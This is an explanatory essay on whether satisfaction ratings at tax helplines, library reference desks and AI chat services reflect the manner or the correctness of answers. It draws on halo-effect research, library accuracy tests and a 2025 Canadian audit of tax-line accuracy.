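# User satisfaction ratings in helplines and AI assistants: do they measure manner or correctness?

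## What a satisfaction rating can and cannot show

A satisfaction rating is a user's score of a service encounter or a single answer, such as a star rating, a number on a survey scale or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply. Helplines, library desks, government advice services and AI assistants all collect these ratings, largely because they cost almost nothing to collect. Managers use them to compare agents and to show their superiors evidence of quality, and AI developers train models on them. But people use these services because they do not know the answer, so they are poor judges of whether the answer was good, though they can judge very well whether the person on the line was kind. A five-star score might reflect the quality of the answer, the kindness or both, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

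### One call to a tax line

Suppose a woman sells a flat she inherited from her father and calls a tax helpline to ask whether she must declare the gain. Under her country's rules, she must. The agent listens patiently, offers his condolences, and confidently tells her that inherited property is exempt. His manner is excellent, but his answer is incorrect. Manner is how the user is treated, which includes courtesy, warmth and attention as well as agreement, confidence and style of expression. Correctness means being right by a standard independent of the user's opinion, in this case the tax code.

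On another day she gets an agent who sighs, cuts her off, says "Yes, declare it" and ends the call. This answer is right, and most people would prefer this call if they knew that, but she rang because she doesn't know the answer.

An agent can also give a correct answer that doesn't help. Suppose he correctly tells a caller that she must declare the gain on a flat and needs a valuation of it from the month her father died. Nobody made one, her return is due on Friday, and he has nothing to suggest. Resolution means that the user's problem goes away, so he hasn't resolved hers. Conversely, a technician who misreads a fault may still fix it by restarting the machine.

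Perceived resolution is the user's own report that the problem is gone. A caller who gets a wrong answer from a kind agent can sincerely tick "yes, resolved". Companies often label these reports simply "resolution", which hides that they come from the same person, in the same mood, as the satisfaction rating. Measuring correctness takes someone who knows the right answer. One method is the unobtrusive test, in which testers pose as ordinary users and ask questions whose answers they already know.

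### How much of the answer the user can see

Observability is how much of an answer's correctness the user can see when rating it. Someone who receives a new password can tell within seconds whether it works. A mistake in tax advice may not show until the assessment arrives a year later, and some mistakes never show. If an adviser wrongly tells a man that he does not qualify for a benefit, he does not apply, and nothing afterwards will reveal the mistake.

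Economists call things of this kind credence goods, whose quality remains expensive to judge even after purchase. Repairs and medical treatment are the standard cases. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added this category to search goods, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns through use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good.

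Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, attribute the difficulty to customers not knowing what they need. If a car needs a small adjustment and the garage replaces the whole engine, the owner can see afterwards that the problem is gone, but not whether the diagnosis was correct. They cite an estimate from a Department of Transportation survey that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. If that is roughly right, many motorists have been satisfied with repairs they did not need.

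This literature is mostly about experts who cheat customers. Helpline users also know less than the agents they consult, but the agents generally have no motive to cheat them. A tax agent, for example, gains nothing by giving a wrong answer.

Observability also depends on who receives the answer and when the survey goes out. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative. The comparison is only suggestive, because doctors' families may also differ in health or in their willingness to have surgery. As for timing, a caller can hardly judge tax advice five minutes after the call but can judge it fairly well once the tax assessment arrives.

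### The halo effect

A user who cannot tell whether an answer is right still has to give a rating, and she might base it on her general impression of the person who answered. Psychologists use the term "halo effect", which goes back to Edward Thorndike, for the tendency of a general impression to influence ratings of separate qualities.

Thorndike (1920), in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, started from a study of employees at two large industrial firms. Their superiors' ratings of different traits, such as intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability, correlated very highly and to very similar degrees. He concluded that the raters were probably unable to judge each trait separately. They thought of a man as rather good or rather inferior overall and shaded every rating accordingly. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one judge who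 rated 137 aviation cadets. That judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with physique is suspicious because there is no obvious reason why more intelligent cadets should be that much better built.

A correlation between ratings of different traits does not prove a halo effect. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) points out that people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average, in which case a rater who scores them high on both is accurate. Some later specialists thought real and illusory overlap so hard to separate that they proposed a moratorium on statistical measures of halo in applied research. In customer surveys, too, if callers who rate an agent as courteous also rate him as accurate, the cause may be a halo effect,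 or courteous agents may know more.

Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a strong accent in English. In one he was warm and said that he enjoyed discussion with students. In the other he was cold and said that he set weekly quizzes because he could not trust them to do the reading. Half of the 118 students saw each version. On an eight-point scale of liking, the warm instructor averaged 5.48 and the cold one 3.18, as intended. The students also rated his looks, mannerisms and accent. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found it irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, and a large majority of the second group disliked it. To check that he had not smiled more in one film, the experimenters showed silent footage to 34 other students,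 whose ratings hardly differed between the versions.

The students did not know they were doing this. When the experimenters asked some of them whether their liking for the instructor had affected the other ratings, most said no. The experimenters asked others the reverse question, and those who had seen the cold version reported that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, which had cause and effect backwards. So an organisation cannot remove the halo effect by putting "courtesy" and "accuracy" on separate lines of the form, or by asking users to set their feelings aside.

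The appeal of an accent is a matter of taste, so it is unclear how far this finding carries over to factual advice, such as whether inherited property is exempt from tax. Two other experiments come closer, because they suggest that impressions of a person can also affect judgments of their competence. Landy and Sigall (1974), whose work Nisbett and Wilson describe, found that male students marked an essay higher when they believed that an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* found that students who believed a lecturer was warm judged him a more effective teacher than students who believed he was cold. But none of these studies asked people whether a factual answer was true.

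### Three questions that need separate evidence

Disputes about satisfaction ratings tend to run together three questions, about levels, prediction and incentives.

Two averages are enough to show whether satisfaction is high while correctness is low, and they need not come from the same users. But they don't show whether satisfaction follows correctness. Suppose 600 of a helpline's 1,000 callers get a right answer and 900 say they are satisfied. The satisfied callers might consist of 570 of the 600 with right answers (95%) and 330 of the 400 with wrong ones (82.5%), in which case satisfaction follows correctness to some extent. Or they might consist of 540 and 360, which is 90% of each group, in which case satisfaction does not follow correctness at all.

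To find out whether manner or correctness better predicts why one call scores higher than another, a researcher needs to measure both for the same calls. The answer also depends on how much each of them varies. If every agent at a helpline is equally polite, politeness cannot explain why one call scored five and another three, however much callers care about it. Correctness will likewise look irrelevant if every answer is right. Using perceived resolution as the predictor adds another problem. The same person reports both resolution and satisfaction, so their overall impression of the call can raise or lower both ratings (a halo effect), and some of the resulting correlation may have nothing to do with whether the problem was solved.

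The effect of rewarding high ratings on agents' behaviour depends on how hard it is to improve manner and correctness, as well as on what users respond to. An agent can learn a script of apologies in an afternoon, but learning the tax code takes years. So even if correctness is the better predictor of ratings across existing calls, a bonus for high ratings could still mainly make agents friendlier.

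### A worked model

A small model makes the role of observability concrete. It is an illustration, and nobody has estimated its numbers from data. Let manner and true correctness each run from −1 (worst) to +1 (best), and suppose that users care far more about being right than about being nice:

Rating = 0.2 × manner + 0.8 × perceived correctness

Users cannot see correctness in full. They see a share q of it, which is the observability, and they fill in the rest from the agent's manner. This is the halo effect in its simplest form:

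Perceived correctness = q × true correctness + (1 − q) × manner

Putting the second line into the first gives the weights that actually drive the rating:

Rating = (1 − 0.8q) × manner + 0.8q × true correctness

At q = 0.3, roughly the position of a caller with fresh tax advice, the effective weights are 0.76 on manner and 0.24 on correctness. At q = 0.9, closer to the password reset, they are 0.28 and 0.72. Suppose one agent is warm but wrong (manner +1, correctness −1) and another is curt but right (−1, +1). The warm agent scores 0.76 − 0.24 = +0.52 at low observability and 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 at high observability. The curt agent's scores have the opposite signs, so the warm agent is rated higher when q is below 0.625 and lower when it is above. Users give correctness four times the weight of manner throughout, and the ranking changes only because they can better tell whether the answer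 is correct.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that users rely on manner to judge what they can't see. If they instead guess at random and are right half the time, the weights at q = 0.3 become 0.2 on manner, 0.24 on correctness and 0.56 on noise. The curt but correct agent then scores slightly higher on average.

| Case | Weight on manner | Weight on correctness | Warm, wrong agent | Curt, right agent |
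|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3, manner fills the gap | 0.76 | 0.24 | +0.52 | −0.52 |
| q = 0.9, manner fills the gap | 0.28 | 0.72 | −0.44 | +0.44 |
| q = 0.3, guesses fill the gap | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 on average | +0.04 on average |

So low observability alone makes ratings noisy, and only a halo tilts them heavily toward manner. But a small halo is enough to reverse the order of the two agents. If users at q = 0.3 fill in a fourteenth of the unseen part from manner and guess at the rest, the two agents tie, and any larger share puts the warm agent ahead. The threshold is this low partly because the first equation gives manner a direct value of 0.2. With 0.1 and 0.9 in that equation, the threshold rises to about 27%.

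Research on services gives the assumption some support. Wirtz and Bateson varied one attribute of a service, held the others constant, and found strong halo effects in the satisfaction ratings. *Selective Halo Effects Arising From Improving the Interpersonal Skills of Frontline Employees*, the closest match to the model, compared two medical clinics, one of which trained its frontline staff in interpersonal skills. The training improved customers' ratings of those staff and of parts of the service the staff had nothing to do with. This spillover appeared only for credence attributes, the ones customers find hard to evaluate. With only two clinics, some other difference between them could have raised the scores, but it is harder to see why it would have raised only the scores for things customers could not easily check.

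The instructor experiment suggests a stronger effect than the model allows, since the students could see the man's face and their liking for him still affected how they judged it. If the same happens with factual answers, manner would affect how users rate the visible part too. Wirtz (2003), in *Halo in customer satisfaction measures*, found a weaker halo effect when respondents believed the survey was meant to develop the service rather than evaluate it, when they rated more attributes, and when they were highly involved with the service, as a woman with a tax bill at stake presumably is.

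The evidence for AI assistants is more indirect. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Beforehand, participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100, just below helpfulness, which ranked highest. Yet of the text features the researchers measured, length had the strongest association with ratings of the responses. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale. People also perceived longer answers as more factual, though this association was small. The density of names and numbers, which the researchers used as a rough marker of informative text, had almost no relation to perceived factuality. These results are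 consistent with users caring about correctness and inferring it from what they can see. They don't show that users inferred wrongly, because the analysis didn't measure whether the answers were true, and longer answers may well contain more correct information.

The same doubt applies to the model. If warm agents are more often right, then it is sensible to judge correctness by manner, and ratings based largely on manner will still pick out the better agents. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997), in *How do I judge my outcome*, studied a related habit, the fair process effect, in which people who find a procedure fair also react better to its outcome. They focused on people who do not know what others received, much like a taxpayer alone on the phone. Whether the habit misleads her depends on how closely manner and correctness are related at that service, and this has to be measured.

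Delaying a survey gives users more time to find out whether the answer was right, but it may also increase halo in their ratings. *Improving the measurement of customer satisfaction* (2001) reported less halo when customers gave their ratings just after consumption than when they gave them after a delay. A survey sent a year after the tax call would reach people who know how the advice turned out, but by then they may remember only a general impression of the call.

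### Who answers, and how the scores bunch

Ratings would have other defects even if every user could see everything. The most familiar is that few people respond. If 1,000 people ring a helpline, 400 reach an agent, 40 of those answer the survey and 36 say they are satisfied, the operator can report 90% satisfaction. But 360 of the people who reached an agent didn't answer, so the number satisfied could be anywhere from 36 to 396 of the 400, or 9% to 99%. Both grateful and furious callers have a reason to reply, so nobody knows in advance whether the missing responses make the rating too high or too low.

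The figure leaves out the other 600, who got an engaged tone or gave up on hold, because a survey at the end of a call cannot reach someone whose call never began. Auditors of Canada's tax line have found both wrong answers and large numbers of callers who could not get through. If a line answers fewer calls and spends more time on each, its rating could rise as its service to the public gets worse. The rating also misses errors that callers discover later. The woman with the kind, mistaken agent learns of the error when the tax office writes to her, long after her five stars were added to the average.

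Scores also bunch at the top. If 95 users in 100 give five stars, nearly all the information comes from the other five users, and a serious fall in accuracy may lower the average only from 4.8 to 4.7, which a manager will reasonably take for noise. Bunching also makes correlations harder for researchers to detect, because the scores vary so little. A weak link between accuracy and satisfaction at such a service is therefore poor evidence that its users do not care about accuracy.

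## Library reference desks

A reference desk is the counter, phone line or chat window where a library's users ask for a fact or for help with research. Librarians have long disagreed about whether to judge a desk by how often its answers are correct or by what users think of the person who helped them. Some researchers scored both manner and correctness on the same visits, so their results show how well one predicts the other.

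### Test questions and the 55 percent rule

The usual way to check the answers is the unobtrusive test. Christensen, Benson and colleagues (1989), in *An Evaluation of Reference Desk Service*, ran a typical one at Brigham Young University. They chose questions like those the desks normally received, such as where the Ogoki River is, and looked up the answers beforehand. Fifteen library employees posed as ordinary users, asked one question at each of five desks, and filled in forms describing the answer and the service, which the researchers scored. The student assistants on duty gave a complete and correct answer to 24 of the 75 questions and a suitable referral on 3 more, or 36% in total. Another 19 answers were right but incomplete, 12 were wrong, and 17 questions got no answer.

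Staff don't know which users are testers, so they can't behave differently for them. The test can also reveal problems that colleagues miss. At Brigham Young, the paraprofessionals who supervised the student assistants rated the students' overall ability to give effective service at 4.2 out of 5. The library's subject specialists, who presumably knew better what a good answer looked like, rated it at 2.7.

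Crowley and Childers tested public libraries by telephone, and Myers and Jirjees did the same with academic ones. According to *Whatever happened to "Always Cite the Source?"* (Agosto and Anderton, 2007), both found that roughly 50 to 60% of answers were correct. Hernon and McClure then tested 26 American libraries that held government documents. They sent library science students to each library with 15 questions, and staff answered 241 of the 390 correctly, or 62%, according to *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010). Hernon and McClure combined this result with earlier ones, which ran from 50% upwards, and in 1986 proposed what became known as the 55 percent rule, that reference librarians answer about 55% of factual and bibliographic questions correctly.

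The librarian gave wrong information in 64% of the failures, and said "don't know" and left it there in only 20%. Users notice when a librarian doesn't know, but they may well not realize that a date or address is wrong.

*Success in answering reference questions* (1987) reports two studies in which librarians knew they were being tested, and they scored in the same range. The scores were therefore probably not caused, or not mainly caused, by librarians making less effort for strangers whose questions seemed unimportant.

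A better objection is that the percentage depends on the questions. Agosto and Anderton rang the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada and asked five easy questions, including the date of Valentine's Day and the population of Montana. They got 117 correct answers out of 125, or 93.6%. In 86 of those calls the librarian named no source, so the caller had no easy way to check. Agosto and Anderton contrast their result with the 34.2% that Dilevko and Dolan found when they tested 21 Canadian public libraries with hard questions about current affairs, such as whether it was legal to sell a particular petrol additive.

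Hubbertz, as summarised by Agosto and Anderton, argued that the 55% figure is steady largely because test designers tend to drop questions that nearly every library gets right or nearly every library gets wrong. Dropping them makes sense for ranking libraries, but it pushes the average score towards the middle. Tewell adds that most questions a desk receives are not short, unusual factual ones, and that including routine questions would raise the score considerably.

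The 55 percent rule means roughly that librarians often fail on moderately difficult factual questions, not that 45% of people leave a library misinformed. This is still a poor result, since such questions are a good reason to ask a librarian.

### Would the user go back?

In 1989, Joan Durrance responded to the accuracy tests with a different measure of success, whether the person asking would be willing to return to the same staff member. According to Jardine's *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story* (1995), library science students in Durrance's study posed as users in a variety of libraries and filled in a questionnaire after each visit. Between 60 and 64% said they would be likely to go back to the same librarian.

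Jardine calls this a high degree of satisfaction, which seems generous. More than a third of the testers would not have chosen that librarian again, and the figure is only a little above 55%. Durrance's testers were training to be librarians, so they may have been stricter about professional behaviour than ordinary users.

Jardine surveyed real users at the University at Albany's library in the autumn of 1993. A graduate student approached people as they finished at the reference desk, except those who had only wanted directions. The survey asked them to rate the librarian from 1 (high) to 5 (low) on knowledge, self-confidence, helpfulness, friendliness, patience, interest and enthusiasm, and to rate their own comfort and overall satisfaction. It also asked whether the librarian had answered the question satisfactorily and, as the main item, whether they would return to this librarian if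 they had a choice.

She handed out 111 forms and got 100 complete ones back. Of those 100 people, 99 said they would return. The average ratings ran from 1.2 for helpfulness to 1.8 for enthusiasm. (One user wrote that she didn't believe she had ever met an enthusiastic librarian.)

In Jardine's most interesting result, five of the six respondents who did not report getting a satisfactory answer were still "very satisfied" with the librarian. Among the 94 who did report one, fewer than three-quarters were very satisfied. Jardine concludes that satisfaction depends on more than correct answers. She is surely right, but six people are too few to show how much more.

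Four of those six said they had not received a satisfactory answer, so it would be a mistake to read the group as people misled by a charming librarian. Three of the four were very satisfied because, they explained, the information was unavailable and the librarian was not to blame. It is reasonable to be satisfied with a librarian who truthfully says that the information is unavailable.

The survey cannot show whether the 94 answers were right, because nobody checked them. "Satisfactorily answered" means only that users thought their questions had been resolved. It also cannot show whether people would return to a librarian who had misinformed them, since they would first have to discover the error. And because 99 people in 100 gave the same reply to the main question, there is hardly any variation to explain. The librarians also knew about the survey, so their manner on those days may not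 have been typical, although Jardine's department head did not expect them to change their behaviour.

Albany's 99% and the 55 percent rule come from different libraries and different kinds of question, so comparing them doesn't show that users are happy with wrong answers. The largest group of Albany's users wanted guidance with research, for which there is often no single right answer.

### What each side gets right

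Supporters of Durrance's measure have a good point that reference desks do more than answer factual questions. A student who doesn't know how to begin an essay needs someone to find out what she is trying to do and suggest where to look. A test question about a river's location doesn't measure this kind of help. The way staff treat users also affects whether users ask at all. Norlin (2000) reports in *Reference Evaluation* that some international students at the University of Arizona had avoided the desk because other students had spoken badly of it. Some students did not feel welcome there even though they knew the advice was good.

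People can also reasonably care about how they are treated. Jardine opens with a surly pharmacist who eventually supplied the right cough medicine, but whom she would probably avoid in future. If two pharmacists are equally accurate, the pleasant one gives better service.

Users generally don't know whether two librarians are equally accurate. Judging librarians by users' willingness to return therefore rewards a pleasant librarian who is wrong, and it may be more harmful still if users take their next question back to him. Green and Peach, in *Assessment of reference instruction as a teaching and learning activity*, sum up the objection of Durrance's critics as "wrong answers, however charmingly delivered, are still wrong answers".

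The measure is also easy to score well on. When Green and Peach surveyed users with fairly complex questions at the University of Illinois-Springfield, 98% said they would definitely ask the librarian for help again.

### Accuracy and manner on the same visits

Elzy, Nourie and colleagues (1991), in *Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library*, scored librarians on both manner and correctness. In April 1989 they sent 20 undergraduates to the main library of Illinois State University to question 19 named librarians. Each librarian got about ten questions, for a total of 190 visits. The library's own collection could answer all 58 questions used, which were chosen from hundreds. Some were factual, and others were requests for material, such as articles about the short story "The Lottery". Each student prepared a cover story in case the librarian wanted to know more. The librarians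 had agreed to be studied at some point that year but did not know when.

The students recorded what they were told, and the researchers scored it from 0 to 15. A complete and correct answer earned 15. Leading the student to a single source containing the answer earned 14, and merely pointing the student towards it earned 12. A suitable referral to a specific person or source earned 10, a partial answer 9, no answer 5 and a wrong answer 0. The students also rated the librarian's manner from 0 to 10 on 24 questions, such as whether the librarian looked approachable and had a friendly attitude, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

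In 58 of the 190 visits (31%), the student received a complete and correct answer. Counting every visit that scored 10 or more brings the total to 111 (58%). This broader count is fair if part of a university library's job is to steer students to sources. In 36 visits (19%), the student got a wrong answer, an unsuitable source or an unsuitable referral.

The correlation between accuracy and manner across visits was 0.25, which is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Manner accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy, so a student could not have judged an answer well by how kind the librarian was. Elzy and colleagues call the two "only minimally associated".

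That conclusion is right about single visits but may be too pessimistic about librarians. The researchers also published each librarian's average scores, and across the 19 librarians those averages correlate at about 0.62 (0.57 without the one who scored far below the rest on manner). The librarians whom students liked tended to be more accurate. On any one visit, a good librarian may get a question outside her field or a student in a bad mood, but some of this luck evens out over ten visits.

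| Librarian | Manner (0–10) | Accuracy (0–15) |
|---|---|---|
| No. 5 | 8.75 | 13.89 |
| No. 19 | 8.66 | 9.67 |
| No. 12 | 7.36 | 11.89 |
| No. 11 | 5.74 | 7.22 |
| Average over all visits | 7.83 | 10.15 |

Librarian No. 5 scored best for both manner and accuracy, and No. 11 was close to the worst on both. But No. 19 had the third-highest score for manner and below-average accuracy, while No. 12 ranked fourth from the bottom for manner and fourth from the top for accuracy. Using manner scores to pick the most accurate librarians would have worked much better than chance, but it would have wrongly placed No. 19 above No. 12.

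The 0.62 correlation between manner and accuracy calls for caution, partly because it comes from only nineteen librarians. Librarians on the same floor faced many of the same questions, and one floor came last on both measures, so part of the correlation may reflect the floor and its questions. The accuracy scale also gives extra points for leading a student to a source, which the student probably experiences as kindness too. And students rated manner after the librarian had helped them or failed to, so a visible failure could have lowered the manner score even if the librarian was polite.

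The time librarians spent with the student had no appreciable correlation with accuracy (0.10), but those who spent at least four minutes tended to get higher scores for manner. Harder questions may take longer, which would hide some of the benefit of extra time to accuracy. Even so, a librarian who wanted better ratings would have had more reason to spend longer with the student than to check another reference book.

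Elzy and colleagues asked how the librarians had treated the students, but not whether the students were satisfied or would return. Their results therefore show how well the librarians' manner indicated whether their answers were correct, but not whether satisfaction ratings would have tracked manner or correctness.

Norlin addresses that question more directly, but with a rougher method. Over three semesters, more than a hundred Arizona students took real research questions to the desk without revealing that they were evaluating it. They noted what the staff member said and did, whether the sources directly answered the question, and whether they would approach the same person again. Norlin reports that staff who followed up with a student always received higher marks overall, even when their answer was incorrect. This is what one would expect if ratings follow manner. However, she gives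 no counts and does not explain how she established that an answer was incorrect, so her "always" deserves some caution.

Arizona juniors, seniors and graduate students, who used the desk more, ranked expert knowledge above approachability, while newer students paid more attention to whether the staff looked approachable. Perhaps experienced users are better at telling a good answer from a bad one, or have just stopped being nervous.

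### Manner that improves the answer

Some parts of a librarian's manner, such as asking follow-up questions, also help the librarian find the right answer. Christensen and colleagues wrote 15 of their test questions so that the assistant had to ask follow-up questions to learn what the user needed. In one, the tester began by asking where to find a drug reference book with information on codeine. If the assistant asked what she wanted to know, she said she needed to find out whether it was habit-forming. She had to be asked again before she explained that she was taking a painkiller with codeine in it and wondered whether to worry. An assistant who was friendly but just handed over the book would not have learned her real question.

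The student assistants always asked for more detail when the opening request was obviously vague, such as one for "information on Eskimos", but in only five cases out of ten when the user seemed to know what she wanted.

Gers and Seward (1985) used an unobtrusive survey of Maryland public libraries to look for the behaviours that went with correct answers. According to a summary relayed by Jardine, the librarian's own behaviour was the best predictor of success. This included skill in working out what the user was really asking, interest in the question, comfort with it and, perhaps most importantly, follow-up (checking that the answer had met the need).

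The Maryland researchers then taught these behaviours to more than 200 staff in a three-day workshop and retested the same sixty branches. The trained librarians answered more than 77% of the questions correctly, compared with the usual 55%. If keener librarians were more likely to attend, the workshop explains only part of the gain. But the result still suggests that a librarian's manner affects whether the answer is correct.

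Friendliness itself may not make librarians accurate. Librarians may show interest and comfort partly because they know the subject, and the behaviours most clearly linked to a right answer are forms of questioning and checking. A librarian who asks "Does this completely answer your question?" in a flat voice can still catch a mistake that a warm librarian who skips the question will miss. Ratings of courtesy would therefore capture only some of what mattered in Maryland.

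### Chat transcripts and exit surveys

Chat reference software keeps a full transcript, and many services show the user a short survey at the end, so researchers can compare a rating with what the librarian did. Kwon and Gregory did this for a public library system in *The Effects of Librarians' Behavioral Performance on User Satisfaction*. Of ten recommended behaviours, five strongly predicted satisfaction. Two of these, listening cordially and inviting the user to return, are matters of manner. Another two, searching for information and providing sources, are the substance of the service. The fifth, asking whether the answer was complete, is a bit of both. Users in this study evidently rewarded substance as well as politeness.

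Logan, Barrett and Pagotto (2019), in *Dissatisfaction in Chat Reference Users*, looked for what annoys users. Their service covered university libraries in Ontario. It handled 9,424 chats between June and December 2016, and users completed a survey for 1,395 of them. The researchers took all 217 chats with a neutral or dissatisfied response and a random 256 of the satisfied ones, then coded each transcript for 13 behaviours.

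In Logan and colleagues' statistical model, a professional tone reduced the odds of a dissatisfied or neutral response by about 72%, with the other behaviours held constant. Showing interest or empathy halved the odds. Being passed to another operator nearly tripled them, and a referral elsewhere raised them by about 70%. These results fit the idea that manner and convenience drive ratings. But the model classified only 68.5% of the chats correctly, compared with the 54% it would have got right by labelling every chat satisfied. Much of the dissatisfaction therefore had other causes, possibly including the quality of the answers, which the study did not measure.

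They found that clarifying questions roughly doubled the odds of a bad response. Yet such questions helped librarians in Maryland find the right answer, and the Brigham Young assistants neglected to ask them. Difficult requests need more clarification and also go wrong more often, so the questions themselves may not be what annoyed people. Still, a librarian whose pay depended on ratings would have some reason to stop asking them. Referrals raise the same problem, since sending a user to someone who knows the subject is often correct.

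Logan and colleagues also describe a study by Nilsen with contrary findings. Library science students brought their own questions to chat and other services, and were more often dissatisfied when the librarian skipped the clarifying questions. In the virtual encounters, the librarian's friendliness or helpfulness did not correlate with the students' willingness to use the service again. The students had learned how a reference interview should go, so they could notice when a librarian left it out. This suggests that ratings may reflect manner less closely when users know what competent help looks like.

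Ordinary users sometimes notice poor answers too. Logan and colleagues review a chat service at Illinois State University where 14.3% of survey respondents were dissatisfied, and their complaints seem to have been mainly about the quality of the answers and the librarian's knowledge. *The chat reference interview*, however, analyses transcripts from Texas A&M, where 82% of chats contained signs of satisfaction although only about 10% of operators had restated the question to check that they understood it.

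## Tax helplines and government chatbots

Most questions to a tax helpline have a right answer that the caller doesn't know, and government auditors sometimes call to check what the agents say. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects federal taxes and pays out benefits, is the most complete recent example because it surveyed callers about their satisfaction at around the time auditors tested its answers. The survey found that 77% of callers were satisfied, while the auditors found that 17% of answers to one type of question were accurate. The two figures describe different calls, which explains much of the contrast, but the results still reflect poorly on the agency.

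### The 2025 audit in Canada

The accuracy figure comes from *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*, which the Office of the Auditor General of Canada published in October 2025. Between February and May 2025, its auditors made 167 calls in an unobtrusive test similar to those in libraries. They asked up to five general questions that agents could answer without opening a taxpayer's file. Agents answered accurately 17% of the time on individual taxes, 56% on benefits and 54% on business taxes. Many accurate answers left something out, and only about a third of the answers on benefits and business taxes were complete.

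The auditors also checked 153 recordings of real calls, 51 on each subject. Some callers asked general questions, and others asked about their own accounts.

| Subject | Auditors' test calls (general questions) | Recorded calls, general questions | Recorded calls, account questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% accurate | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

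Real callers with general questions got accurate answers more often than the auditors did, by 26 to 33 percentage points. Chance may explain some of this gap, because the sample contained few such calls. The published percentages for individual taxes are consistent with only eight general calls, four of which were answered accurately. The auditors' questions were probably also harder than the usual ones. If the auditors asked every agent the same few questions, one that nearly every agent got wrong would have lowered the score considerably, just as the choice of questions changed the scores of library desks.

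The Canada Revenue Agency replied in November 2025 with *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training*, which notes that the 17% comes from only 50 calls and that about 80% of the calls the agency receives concern the caller's own account. It adds that the agency's quality monitors, who review more than 100,000 recordings a year, found the information accurate in 92% of calls and the service professional in 96%.

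The small number of calls is the weakest of these objections. With 50 calls, a result of 17% is plausible if the true rate is anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but not if it is 92%. The point about account calls is good, and the auditors' own recordings support it, at least for individual taxes and benefits. Agents did much worse on account questions about business taxes, but officials don't mention this in their reply. Officials are surely right that general questions are harder because the answer often depends on the caller's circumstances, but that is also why people call instead of reading the website.

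As for the 92%, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada rechecked 51 of the agency's internal evaluations and found the accuracy ratings about right but the completeness ratings too high. The agency's evaluators had rated every business-tax call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% accurate and only 50% complete. In one case, an evaluator had checked a single answer and passed the call, although the agent's other answers were wrong. The auditors also found that when an evaluator did spot an error, nobody acted to correct it with the caller.

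The Canada Revenue Agency is probably right that most callers get accurate information, but it has less reason to be pleased with how it handles general questions. It kept quoting the overall figure, and in February 2026 it repeated both percentages in *The level of service you can expect from the CRA* (2026), an announcement for the new tax season.

### Why 77% and 17% do not make a correlation

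The 77% is the agency's own average for the share of callers satisfied with their call experience. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that it came from surveys of less than 2% of answered calls and excluded everyone who had failed to reach an agent. That omission is large, because in the year to March 2025 agents answered 10.4 million of the 32.2 million calls the agency received. The agency diverted another 8.6 million to an automated service without offering an agent.

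Two per cent of 10.4 million is about 200,000 calls, so the survey may well have been big enough. But the respondents were self-selected, and the two percentages describe different calls. The 17% comes from calls by auditors who asked a few general questions about individual tax, while the 77% comes from calls by members of the public who asked about all sorts of things, mostly their own accounts. Nobody has shown how satisfied people were after a wrong answer.

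Suppose the survey had the same mix as the agency's calls, with 80% about accounts and 20% general. The overall satisfaction figure would be 77% if 96% of the account callers and none of the general callers were satisfied. It would also be 77% if 71% of the account callers and all of the general callers were satisfied. The published average therefore doesn't show whether people with general questions, who got the most wrong answers, were satisfied.

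The gap between accuracy and satisfaction nearly disappears under some assumptions about the mix of calls. Agents were accurate on 93% of recorded account calls about individual taxes. If four-fifths of all calls are of that type and agents are accurate on only 17% of the rest, overall accuracy is about 78%, close to the 77% satisfaction rate. Replacing the 17% with the 50% accuracy found in recorded general calls raises the overall figure to about 84%. But a match between the accuracy and satisfaction rates would prove no more than the mismatch did about whether satisfaction ratings measure correctness.

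The split between account and general calls suggests that a satisfaction survey would miss errors in the general ones. In the recordings about individual taxes and benefits, 45% of account questions concerned MyAccount, the agency's online portal. Callers can easily check advice about logging in, but often can't easily check advice about eligibility. On individual taxes, then, the agency was more accurate on account questions, where callers could more easily check the answers, than on general ones. Satisfaction ratings could track correctness quite well across most of the agency's calls and still reveal almost nothing about errors on general questions.

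The agency could answer much of the question of whether ratings measure manner or correctness by matching surveys to recordings. It already has people who listen to calls and score them. They could score the calls of people who filled in the survey, and the agency could then compare the ratings from callers who were given right answers with those from callers who were given wrong ones.

Callers' complaints rose even though the 77% figure held steady. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, complaints about the contact centres' service rose from 1,673 in 2021–22 to 4,104 in 2024–25. *Ombudsperson flags rising frustration with CRA services in new report* (Niari, 2026) describes a 27% rise in complaints about the agency as a whole in 2025–26. The most common subject was incomplete, inaccurate or unclear information from service staff, according to the Chinese-language outlet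 华侨网 in *太离谱！CRA竟给纳税人提供错误信息，逾三分之一来电无人接* (2026). Some callers do discover bad answers and object to them. But four thousand complaints are a tiny fraction of ten million answered calls, and people can complain about a wrong answer only if they find out it was wrong.

David Rotfleisch, a tax lawyer interviewed in Castanet's *Get bad advice from the Canada Revenue Agency?*, says Canadians are responsible for filing an accurate return even if they relied on the agency's advice, though they can appeal any resulting interest or fees.

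### What the agency rewarded

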